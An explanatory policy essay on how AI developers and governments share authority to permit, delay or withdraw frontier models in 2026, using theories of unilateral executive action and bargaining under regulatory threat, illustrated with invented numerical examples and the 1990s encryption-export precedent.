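# How AI developers and regulators behave when authority over model release is divided

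## Who can permit, delay or withdraw an AI model

Deployment authority is the power to permit, delay, restrict or withdraw access to an AI model. Developers hold most of it because they build the models and run the computers the models need. Governments hold some through laws on exports and public purchasing, newer laws on AI, and voluntary arrangements with companies. Authority is divided when no single actor can both put a model into use and keep it in use if the others object.

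The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Three US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) clearly lead in building them, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build them. Official concern grew in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it to attack critical computer networks, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

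### What the developer controls

The developer chooses what to train, how to test it and when to call it finished. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software design has the whole working model, so the developer's choice to keep or publish the weights largely determines what anyone can do about the model afterwards.

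Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers and sell access over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. All the computing happens on machines the developer controls, so the developer can choose its customers, add filters after launch, watch for misuse, or stop answering altogether.

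Developers use these controls routinely. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how Anthropic first gave Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, while OpenAI ran a similar consortium called Daybreak. These are examples of staged release, in which selected users get a model before the public does. With Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

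A government can force a developer to withdraw a model at short notice, and the withdrawal can affect more people than the order covers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. A source close to the company told CNN that it had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not tell citizens from non-citizens, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

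Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page but can't delete the copies people have already made. A government can forbid companies within its borders to host the model, which would reduce the number of users but wouldn't remove copies on private disks in other countries. Developers and governments can therefore permit or delay such a model only until its weights are published, and can hardly withdraw it afterward. The White House left these open models outside the testing framework it completed in August 2026. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said that a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open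 models from China.

Rivals can copy a model's abilities even when it runs only on its developer's servers. In distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of nearly 29 million such exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, shutting down Claude would not remove what Alibaba's models gained. Models can also do harm before release. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that staff could misuse an unreleased model or that it could leak to an adversary. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, instead of treating release as the main checkpoint.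 Most of the government powers described below still apply at release.

### What governments can do

As of early December 2026, no US statute gives any agency a general power to approve or block AI models. Federal officials rely on voluntary arrangements and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. The European Union and China have binding rules written for AI.

| Actor | Power | Before or after release | Binding or voluntary |
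|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets the launch date, chooses customers, shuts off server access | Both, but cannot recall published weights | Its own decision |
| US Commerce Department | Requires an export licence, by general rule or by letter to one company | Both | Binding, though lawyers dispute its reach over server access |
| US Department of Defense | Buys or refuses a model, labels a supplier a risk | Both | Binding in defence purchasing, no direct hold on other users |
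| US security and testing agencies | Examine models that developers submit | Mainly before | Voluntary |
| White House | Obtains company promises on audits and internal controls | Both | Voluntary |
| US states | Require risk frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Both | Binding, without a power to approve releases in California |
| European Commission | Demands information and fixes, can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Mainly after | Binding |
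| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | Mainly before | Voluntary |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires a security assessment and filing for public services | Mainly before | Binding |

**Export control.** The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides what US companies may send abroad without a licence. It can publish a rule for a whole class of goods, or send an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June. Export law also applies inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

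The bureau's own record suggests that answering a prompt does not transfer any technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The government could reply that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as possessing it. Harvard Law Review finds that reply weak, because the same regulations exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on this ground, among others.

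According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November has since removed the general export control on model weights, which dated from the Biden administration and which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The new rule covers remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Commerce never enforced the control on weights, and the letter to a single company remains in place.

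**Procurement.** The federal government is also a customer. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company refused changes the department wanted to its models' guardrails for military use, Gold reports in CNN's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. Such a label costs the developer government business and may worry other customers, but it does not take a model away from the public.

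**Voluntary review.** Pre-release review gives the government access to a model for testing before its general release. The executive order of 2 June, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The same section states that it creates no licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part.

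The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. At that point, outsiders did not know which models it covered. It is also unclear how much testing the government can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, inherited agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to major new models before and after release. In November, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, using the body's new name, reported that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing assessments and had $10 million a year to spend. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so the details deserve some caution.

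On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House in which they agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first deadlines, which had not arrived by early December, are 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for a board committee to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

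Three congressional bills would replace much of this improvisation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would come closest to a licensing system, since no advanced model could launch without approval. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three was law on 4 December, and SAFE was still a discussion draft.

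California already requires frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but its law does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) shows that the state was still deciding how to implement the law a year after it passed. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

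**Outside the United States.** The EU's AI Act lets a developer launch a general-purpose model without prior approval. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over such models on 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and fine a provider that refuses. Britain relies on developers' cooperation, and its AI Security Institute has no legal power to hold a model back. Anthropic says the institute joined the testing of Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In China, measures in force since August 2023 require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company needs their acceptance before it opens the service to the public there.

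### Three situations that look alike

Divided authority can mean that both sides must consent, that either side can act alone, or that nobody knows who may decide. People arguing about the events of 2026 often shift between these meanings.

When a model can be released only if both the developer and the government agree, each is a veto player, meaning an actor whose consent is needed to change the status quo. China's filing system works this way for public services, and the MONITOR Act would bring the same arrangement to the United States. Because the status quo is an unreleased model, a regulator can in effect block a release by doing nothing.

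Where either side can act alone, the developer launches a model without the government's consent, and the government intervenes without the developer's. Either one can make a model unavailable, but keeping it available requires both. The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline, but the export rules would not let it make Anthropic restore access.

The last situation is a dispute about the rules themselves. When Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, it took its concern to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Axios treats this as typical of decisions made through improvised channels. By its account, the United States had shown that it could stop a frontier model but had not settled who should decide to do so, or on what evidence. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, criticized the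 approach more harshly to Gold, calling it "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

One way to tell the situations apart is to ask what would happen if a developer launched a model tomorrow without telling anybody. If both sides must consent, the launch is unlawful from the start. If either can act alone, it is lawful and lasts until the government acts. If nobody knows who may decide, the two sides' lawyers disagree and a court may need months to settle the matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows why this test is hard to apply from outside. OpenAI limited the model's launch on 26 June at the government's request, which looks like a consent requirement. Yet the executive order disclaims one, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Because OpenAI complied, there is no direct evidence of what would have happened if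 it had refused.

That unanswered question concerns the fallback outcome, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Anthropic and the government had no agreement about Fable 5 on either 11 June or 13 June, but the model was online on the first date and offline on the second because the letter had changed the fallback. That also changed which side could more easily wait.

### The main events of 2026

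- **February:** The Department of Defense and Anthropic begin an open dispute over military use of the company's models.
- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected partners.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary pre-release review.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public.
- **12 June:** Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.
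- **26 June:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners; Commerce lets a small group use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifts its restrictions on Fable 5, which returns on 1 July.
- **8 July:** Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- **17 July:** CNBC reports that officials now choose which organisations get early access to frontier models.
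- **Early August:** The administration completes its testing framework and does not publish it.
- **29 September:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **4 October:** Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy.
- **19 November:** The rule that removes the standing export control on model weights takes effect.
- **3 December:** The accord's signatories and the White House set deadlines for audits and board reviews.

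These events include three kinds of behaviour that need explaining. Sometimes a party acts alone, as Commerce did on 12 June. Sometimes it makes a public commitment, as the six companies did in September. Parties can also negotiate terms, as Anthropic and the government did between the shutdown of Fable 5 and its return.

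## The view that whoever acts first sets the outcome

After the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5, its disagreement with Anthropic was still unsettled, but the model was offline and someone else had to act to bring it back. Political scientists who study the US presidency have a theory about why such moves tend to last. A president's order changes policy immediately, and it stands until opponents assemble a majority in Congress or win a lawsuit.

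### From persuasion to unilateral action

The theory began as a disagreement with Richard Neustadt, whose 1960 account dominated the study of the presidency for decades. Neustadt observed that presidents have very little formal power, far less than the public expects them to use. They had to persuade others to act, above all members of Congress, so their power depended on personal skill, reputation and prestige. A regulator that took this view of AI would spend its time persuading developers and lawmakers.

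Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, replied that presidents can make law alone and always have. Their examples include the Louisiana Purchase, the desegregation of the military and the internment of Japanese Americans. The Constitution nowhere explicitly grants this power, and Moe and Howell think that is why it has grown. They treat the Constitution as an incomplete contract, which sets up offices and procedures but leaves open many questions about who may do what. A president who acts on one of these open questions gets the policy he wants and may also increase the power of the office.

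Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) developed the argument into a game with a fixed order of moves. Foster's *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (2019) describes the game as a reversal of an older model of lawmaking, with the president moving first and the other branches having to react. Foster also asks how the president came to move first, since Congress could sometimes have legislated before he acted. The same question applies to AI, because Commerce would have had much less room to improvise with export rules if Congress had already passed a licensing law.

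### Why an order stands

The game starts from the policy in force, called the status quo. The president either leaves it alone or replaces it by order. Congress may then pass a law reversing the order. The president may veto that law, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A court may also strike down the order. If neither Congress nor a court overturns the order, it becomes the new status quo.

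Moe and Howell represent policies as points on a line, with Congress's median member at one point and the president further to the right. Suppose the existing policy lies to the left of them both. Under the textbook procedure, Congress moves it to the median member's preferred point, and the president signs because even that is an improvement for him. If he can act alone, he moves it further towards his own preferred point but stops short of it at the "veto pivot", the member whose vote decides whether a veto survives. Most of Congress would like to pull the policy back, but the president vetoes the attempt and just enough members back him. If he went past the pivot, he would lose that member's vote and Congress could override his veto.

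Moe and Howell think that drawing understates the president's advantage because it shows Congress as one person who can respond immediately. Congress has hundreds of members, who each answer to a district or state and judge an order by what it does for their own voters. They share an interest in defending Congress's authority, but each does better by leaving that work to others. A bill to reverse an order has to survive committees, floor votes and filibusters, and the president needs to stop it only once. If it passes, the president can veto it, and Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

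Courts are less predictable, because judges serve for life and a president can't bargain with them as he does with legislators. Moe and Howell still expect judges to uphold most presidential orders, because presidents appoint judges and courts rely on the executive branch to carry out their rulings. That expectation may be out of date. Christenson and Kriner argue in *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism* that courts have become more assertive in checking important unilateral policies, both domestic and foreign.

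The big exception is an order that needs new funds, because the president can't win by blocking Congress when he needs it to act. A letter that stops one AI model costs the government almost nothing, while a standing system of pre-release review needs laboratories, computers and well-paid staff. On Moe and Howell's reasoning, the executive branch should find it much easier to halt a release than to build a lasting procedure for approving releases.

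The theory concerns the branches of one government, so applying it to AI means adding a private company. A developer can't repeal an order, but it can sue, and it can take actions of its own, some of which no government can undo.

### An example on a scale from 0 to 100

The numbers in this example are invented. Let 0 mean that a developer withholds a model completely and 100 mean that anyone can use it without restriction. The developer wants 90 and launches the model on its own servers at that level. The agency wants 30. A reviewing body, such as a court or legislature, prefers 60 and overturns any order more than 20 points from 60. All three prefer outcomes closer to their own number and know the others' numbers.

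The reviewer will leave alone any order between 40 and 80. If the agency orders 30, the outcome it prefers, the reviewer overturns the order and imposes 60, which is 30 points from that preference. The agency therefore orders 40, because that order survives and is only 10 points away. A court that struck down the order without replacing it would return the model to 90, giving the agency even more reason to stay within that range.

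The developer acted first here, but this did not help because its launch lasted only until the agency acted. Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been public for three days in June when the letter came. In this theory, the advantage comes from getting ahead of whoever could reverse the move. The agency can reverse the launch of a model hosted on servers almost immediately, while the developer has to wait for the reviewer.

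This changes if the developer publishes the weights before the agency acts. Nobody can recall the copies, so suppose the strictest possible order now reduces access only to 75. The agency issues that order and the reviewer lets it stand, so the outcome is 75, although both would have preferred 60.

| Invented case | Orders the reviewer leaves alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agency issues no order | None issued | 90 |
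| The agency orders a change to a server-hosted model | 40 to 80 | 40 |
| Same, with a reviewer that tolerates only 5 points | 55 to 65 | 55 |
| Same, with a reviewer that tolerates 35 points | 25 to 95 | 30 |
| The developer publishes the weights before the order | 40 to 80 | 75 |
| The order comes before publication and the developer obeys it | 40 to 80 | 40 |

When a model stays on the developer's servers, the outcome depends mostly on how much the reviewer will tolerate. Moe and Howell argue, in effect, that Congress tolerates a lot because reversing anything is slow and difficult. Timing matters more when the weights might get out. An agency that expects them to be published has to act beforehand, possibly before it knows much about the model, or accept 75.

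### What counts of executive orders show

Howell expected presidents to issue fewer orders when the other party controls one or both chambers of Congress. If presidents simply went around a hostile Congress, one would expect more. He reasoned that a hostile Congress narrows the range of orders that can survive, so fewer existing policies are worth the trouble of changing. In the example, if the reviewer preferred 75 instead of 60, it would hold the agency to 55.

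Howell tested this by counting significant executive orders, meaning those that the media covered or that Congress or the courts mentioned. Kaufman and Rogowski's 2023 study, *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, reports that he found presidents issued fewer of them under divided government. The study suggests that his count was too narrow, because presidents also act through memoranda, proclamations and other instruments, many of which have the same legal force and attract less attention. Kaufman and Rogowski collected 33,921 directives from 1946 to 2020 and used a text model, trained partly on earlier scores for executive orders, to identify the significant ones.

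For executive orders alone, the study found the same negative relationship with divided government as Howell, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Memoranda and other less visible directives were clearly more common under divided government, and with all instruments combined, the main model implies roughly a quarter more significant directives a year than under unified government. Presidents facing divided government were also 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to use an executive order or proclamation for a given significant directive. The data are observational and can't show what presidents decided not to do. Still, the study seriously weakens the idea that a hostile Congress makes presidents hold back, since they seem to change the form of the directive instead.

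An is-informed letter fits that pattern rather well because it binds one company without a published rule. The resemblance is limited, though, because customers notice when a popular model stops working, while few people notice a memorandum about procurement.

Another criticism is that although presidents issue many executive orders, this does not make them powerful. In *The Elusive Search for Presidential Power*, Chiou and Rothenberg (2014) built three models of the limits on a president. The president needs nobody's agreement in the first, must satisfy the median member of the chamber in the second, and must satisfy the median member of the chamber's majority party in the third. They then scored the significance of executive orders and found that the third model best matched the pattern from 1947 to 2002.

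Chiou and Rothenberg explain the reasoning in an article for the London School of Economics. They count a president as powerful only if he can move policy his way without even the tacit agreement of others. Congress can obstruct him without repealing his orders, for example by attaching conditions to budgets or holding up appointments. A president who expects this will write an order that the majority party will accept. Because nobody then overturns it, he appears to have succeeded in acting alone.

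I find this the most awkward objection for anyone who wants to test the theory on AI.

An unchallenged order could mean that the agency was strong or that it had made concessions before signing. In the numerical example, suppose that leaders of the majority party control the agency's budget and dislike anything below 50. The agency orders 50, and the reviewer does not intervene. An observer who sees only the order can't tell that the agency gave up 10 points it could have defended in court. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of what the agency wanted beforehand, from drafts, leaks or testimony.

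### Whether acting alone costs public support

If Congress and the courts are slow, voters might still punish a president for bypassing them. Reeves and Rogowski tested this in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), using three survey experiments with about 1,700 US adults. Respondents read about fictional presidential candidates, each with a policy goal, who were randomly described as planning to reach it through Congress or alone. Respondents rated candidates lower when they planned to act alone, and the drop was largest among those who agreed with the policy. Opponents already disliked the candidate, so the method mattered less to them.

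Supporters also have a practical reason to prefer legislation. Reeves and Rogowski cite a count in which later presidents amended, superseded or revoked about half of the executive orders issued from 1937 to 2015. So an order that survives Congress and the courts may still not last long after the president who signed it leaves office.

Other politicians can make acting alone riskier for a president. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) reports five experiments in national surveys, in which support for an executive action fell when members of Congress objected to it on constitutional or policy grounds. A divided Congress that can't pass a law may therefore still be able to make an agency reconsider with a few hearings and critical interviews. *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*, by the same two researchers, argues that public opinion is what stops presidents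 from acting alone more aggressively.

But the evidence for a public penalty is mixed. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* reports a preregistered panel survey designed to improve on the earlier experiments. It found no sign that people react badly to unilateral action and some sign that they like it. Respondents were more willing to punish a president who failed to deliver the promised policy. Rogowski and Christenson themselves disagree about how often presidents act alone. According to the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), Rogowski finds that they do so quite often, while Christenson finds that significant unilateral actions are rare because presidents fear the public's reaction.

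Applied to AI, the newer survey suggests that an agency that blocks a model and turns out to be wrong may face a smaller political penalty than one that waits and then has to explain an attack. But these experiments dealt with presidents and candidates. Officials in an export-control office never face voters, so any penalty would have to reach them through the White House.

### Encryption in the 1990s

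The best-known case of a first move that no government could take back is the release of PGP, a free encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published in 1991. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition at the time, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible breaches of export law and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Even a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

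Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, went to court instead. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. According to the news outlet SAN (2026), a federal judge's ruling that code is speech protected by the First Amendment pushed the Clinton administration to act. In November 1996 President Clinton signed an executive order that moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. In 1999 an appeals panel held the limits on publishing unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing finished, and the case ended a few years later on a technicality.

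PGP closely fits the published-weights row of the table. The theory explains the change in the law less well. It takes each side's preferences as given, but the president relaxed his own government's controls by executive order, so something had changed what the government wanted. PGP's spread may have contributed by making the controls look pointless. Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure to relax them in the same years, and the sequence of events can't show how much each mattered.

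Model weights differ from encryption software in ways that probably favour the government. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest models need expensive hardware owned by relatively few companies, which a government can pressure. Developers may also have a weaker legal position. SAN cites Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who sees no reason to treat distributing weights automatically as protected speech. No court has settled the question. The lawsuit over the June directive made no First Amendment argument and disputed only what export law covers.

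### A release that matters although nobody uses the model

A developer's first move can also affect the outcome by changing what a regulator does next. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studied this with data from simulated bargaining, trading and persuasion games between language models. In the study, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to deal on their behalf. A regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds they may bargain and whether they may exchange messages, to get the fairest or most efficient result once both sides have chosen their best models.

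In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob can choose among four models. Under the fairest rules, Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46, although neither uses the fifth model.

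Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Using 13 models, they recomputed the games for every way of adding one model to a smaller set. This gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and each goal of the regulator. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

Letting the regulator ban a single model made the effect more common in these games, even though one would expect the extra power to help the regulator. The rate rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, and from 18.3 to 35.7 percent in persuasion games with one that wanted efficiency. The ban gave the regulator more ways to respond to a release, and some of those responses also shifted money from one side to the other. The rate eventually fell once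 the regulator could ban many models.

Alice gains because the regulator responds immediately and exactly as she would wish, whereas in Moe and Howell's theory the first mover gains because Congress is too slow to respond. The study's setup is quite different from a real dispute over release. The data come from simulated games with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the regulator knows every payoff, and developers' decisions about when to release aren't modeled. The study shows that a release could move a regulator in this way, but it gives no evidence that any developer has planned one for that purpose.

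### Predictions that could fail

If acting first sets the outcome, a model that an agency has forced offline should return on terms close to those the agency first wanted, unless a court or Congress intervenes. If the agency instead lets the model return within weeks on terms the developer had already offered, and the legal position hasn't changed, then acting first gained the agency time but little else. In that case, later bargaining or new evidence about the model must explain the outcome.

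If this view is right, timing should matter far more for open models than for models on a developer's servers. Governments that want to restrict an open model would probably try to act before its developer publishes the weights, and later orders would probably reduce its use only modestly. The view would be wrong if a government sharply cut worldwide use of an open model after publication, for instance by putting pressure on the companies that own the hardware.

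Howell's model also predicts that agencies will ask for less when someone is ready to overturn their orders. After a court rules against an agency, its next order against a developer should be narrower, or at least rest on firmer legal ground. If agencies keep issuing equally sweeping orders after losing in court, the threat of reversal isn't restraining them as the model requires. Kaufman and Rogowski's findings suggest checking informal requests as well as formal orders, since an agency might issue a narrower order and get the rest of what it wants through a phone call.

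## The view that both sides bargain under a threat of regulation

When an agency gets a developer to change its plans with a phone call, it issues no order that a court or Congress could overturn. OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6 though no law required it to, and six companies did something similar when they signed the White House accord. Economists tried to explain similar behavior in the 1990s, when factories agreed to cut pollution that no law required them to cut. Their explanation was that the firms expected something worse if they refused. A regulatory threat is the prospect of a binding rule or order that leads a developer to accept terms voluntarily.

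### The price of avoiding a rule

Segerson and Miceli gave this idea its standard form in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they can't agree, the legislature may impose a rule. The firm accepts terms that cost it no more than the cost of the rule times the probability that the legislature imposes it. The regulator accepts terms worth at least its expected gain from the rule.

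This example uses invented numbers and treats an AI developer as the model's firm. If talks fail, there is a 0.4 probability of a licensing rule that would cost the developer 100 and be worth 60 to the regulator. Without a deal, the developer therefore expects to lose 40 and the regulator expects to gain 24. If terms that cost the developer x are also worth x to the regulator, both sides accept any x from 24 to 40.

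| Probability of the rule | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 90 | 72 |

If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the range drops to 12 to 20 and becomes half as wide. At 0.6 the developer would pay up to 60, so a deal could give the regulator as much as the rule would have. Segerson and Miceli had reached the general result a year earlier, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). They found that the more likely a law is, the stricter the agreement's terms generally are. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level of pollution control for society, though this is not guaranteed.

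They also showed that, with a single firm, some agreement that benefits both sides always exists, provided an agreement can deliver the same benefit as the rule at a lower cost. An agreement can be cheaper because the firm chooses its own methods and the government saves on administration. In the example, the rule costs 100 and delivers a benefit of 60, while the agreement delivers one unit of benefit for each unit of cost. If the rule were worth 120 to the regulator, it would accept no less than 48, the developer would offer no more than 40, and there would be no deal.

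Either case could apply to AI. A licensing law for all frontier models might force a developer to run tests that have little to do with its product, and terms written for one model would avoid that waste. But a law can give an agency money, staff and the right to inspect, which a letter of agreement usually can't.

### What fixes the terms within the range

Where the agreement falls within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. A regulator that can make one final demand asks for 40, and a developer in the same position offers 24. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives 32. When the sides trade offers over time, the one that loses less from each delay does better. *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, a paper in the same tradition, added bargaining costs and a chance that the talks would stop, and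 found that the state gains from patience and low bargaining costs.

An order can also change the range of terms both sides would accept. Suppose an agency has taken the developer's model offline, and staying offline until the legislature decides would cost the developer another 15. The developer would now accept terms costing it up to 55. The regulator's minimum is still 24 if it neither gains nor loses from the shutdown itself. Unilateral action serves a different purpose here than in Moe and Howell's theory. The agency may not want to keep the order in force, because the order is useful mainly as something to give up in exchange for better terms.

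When there are several developers, at least one must bear the burden of a deal that protects them all. Suppose two companies would each lose 40 in expectation from a rule, and the regulator will drop it in return for terms worth 30 in total. Either company would gain by accepting the whole burden, but each would prefer the other to do it. If both hold back, they face the rule. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely.

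The regulator could insist that every company sign, but this would give the most reluctant one a lot of influence. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) modeled a regulator negotiating with several firms and found that the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. An agreement signed by a whole industry may therefore include few terms that its most reluctant member opposed.

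### Refusal as a way to win concessions

If each side knew exactly what the other would accept, they could go straight to a deal and would have little reason to quarrel in public. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron explains how uncertainty can lead to refusals. He studied US presidents who vetoed bills that Congress could then rewrite and pass again. Because Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will sign, a president can veto a bill that he prefers to the existing law in order to look harder to please, and the next version may suit him better.

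The same thing can happen between a regulator and a developer. Suppose the probability of the rule is again 0.4, and the regulator doesn't know whether the rule would cost the developer 100 or 70. A developer that would lose 100 accepts terms costing up to 40, while one that would lose 70 accepts terms costing up to 28. The developer with more to lose therefore has a reason to act as if the rule hardly worried it.

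Suppose the regulator demands 40 from a developer that really would lose 100 under the rule. The developer expects the next demand to be 28, but it also sees a one-in-four chance that the talks collapse, leaving it with an expected loss of 40 from the rule. Its average loss from refusing is 31 (three-quarters of 28 plus a quarter of 40), which is less than the 40 demanded, so it refuses terms it could have accepted. But if the regulator thinks most developers would lose 100, it learns little from a refusal and might repeat the demand for 40.

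Cameron found that Congress often made concessions after a veto, especially on important bills under divided government. The comparison with AI has a weakness, because presidents and Congress bargain over dozens of bills and learn about each other, while a developer and an agency may have bargained over a release only once or twice. Either side could badly misjudge the other, which makes damaging refusals more likely.

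### Acting before anyone threatens

Firms can also act before a regulator opens talks. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett studied firms that restrain themselves to discourage campaigns for a law. In the first stage of their three-stage game, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby, which costs them money, while the firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules.

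Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 50 to the public and that a campaign to win it would cost 30. The public would gain 20 by campaigning, so if firms voluntarily adopt restraints worth 20, it does just as well without a campaign. If the campaign would cost 50 or more, the firms can do nothing and still face no law. If it would cost only 5, the firms would have to offer restraints worth 45, and they may prefer to risk a fight in the legislature. So making it easier for the public to organize encourages self-regulation up to a point, but making it easier still can end self-regulation.

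Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that US law left unregulated. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, after Congress had required companies to report what they emitted. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after the study corrected for any effect of pollution on membership. These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. The data begin in 1987, so nobody can compare the years before and after reporting began, and some managers may have cut releases because the published figures embarrassed them, not because they feared a new law.

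*Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, 2003), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, describes a fairly clear case from the chemical industry. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US industry association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as much as tobacco companies. It created a safety programme called Responsible Care, partly to head off government intervention, and required its members to join.

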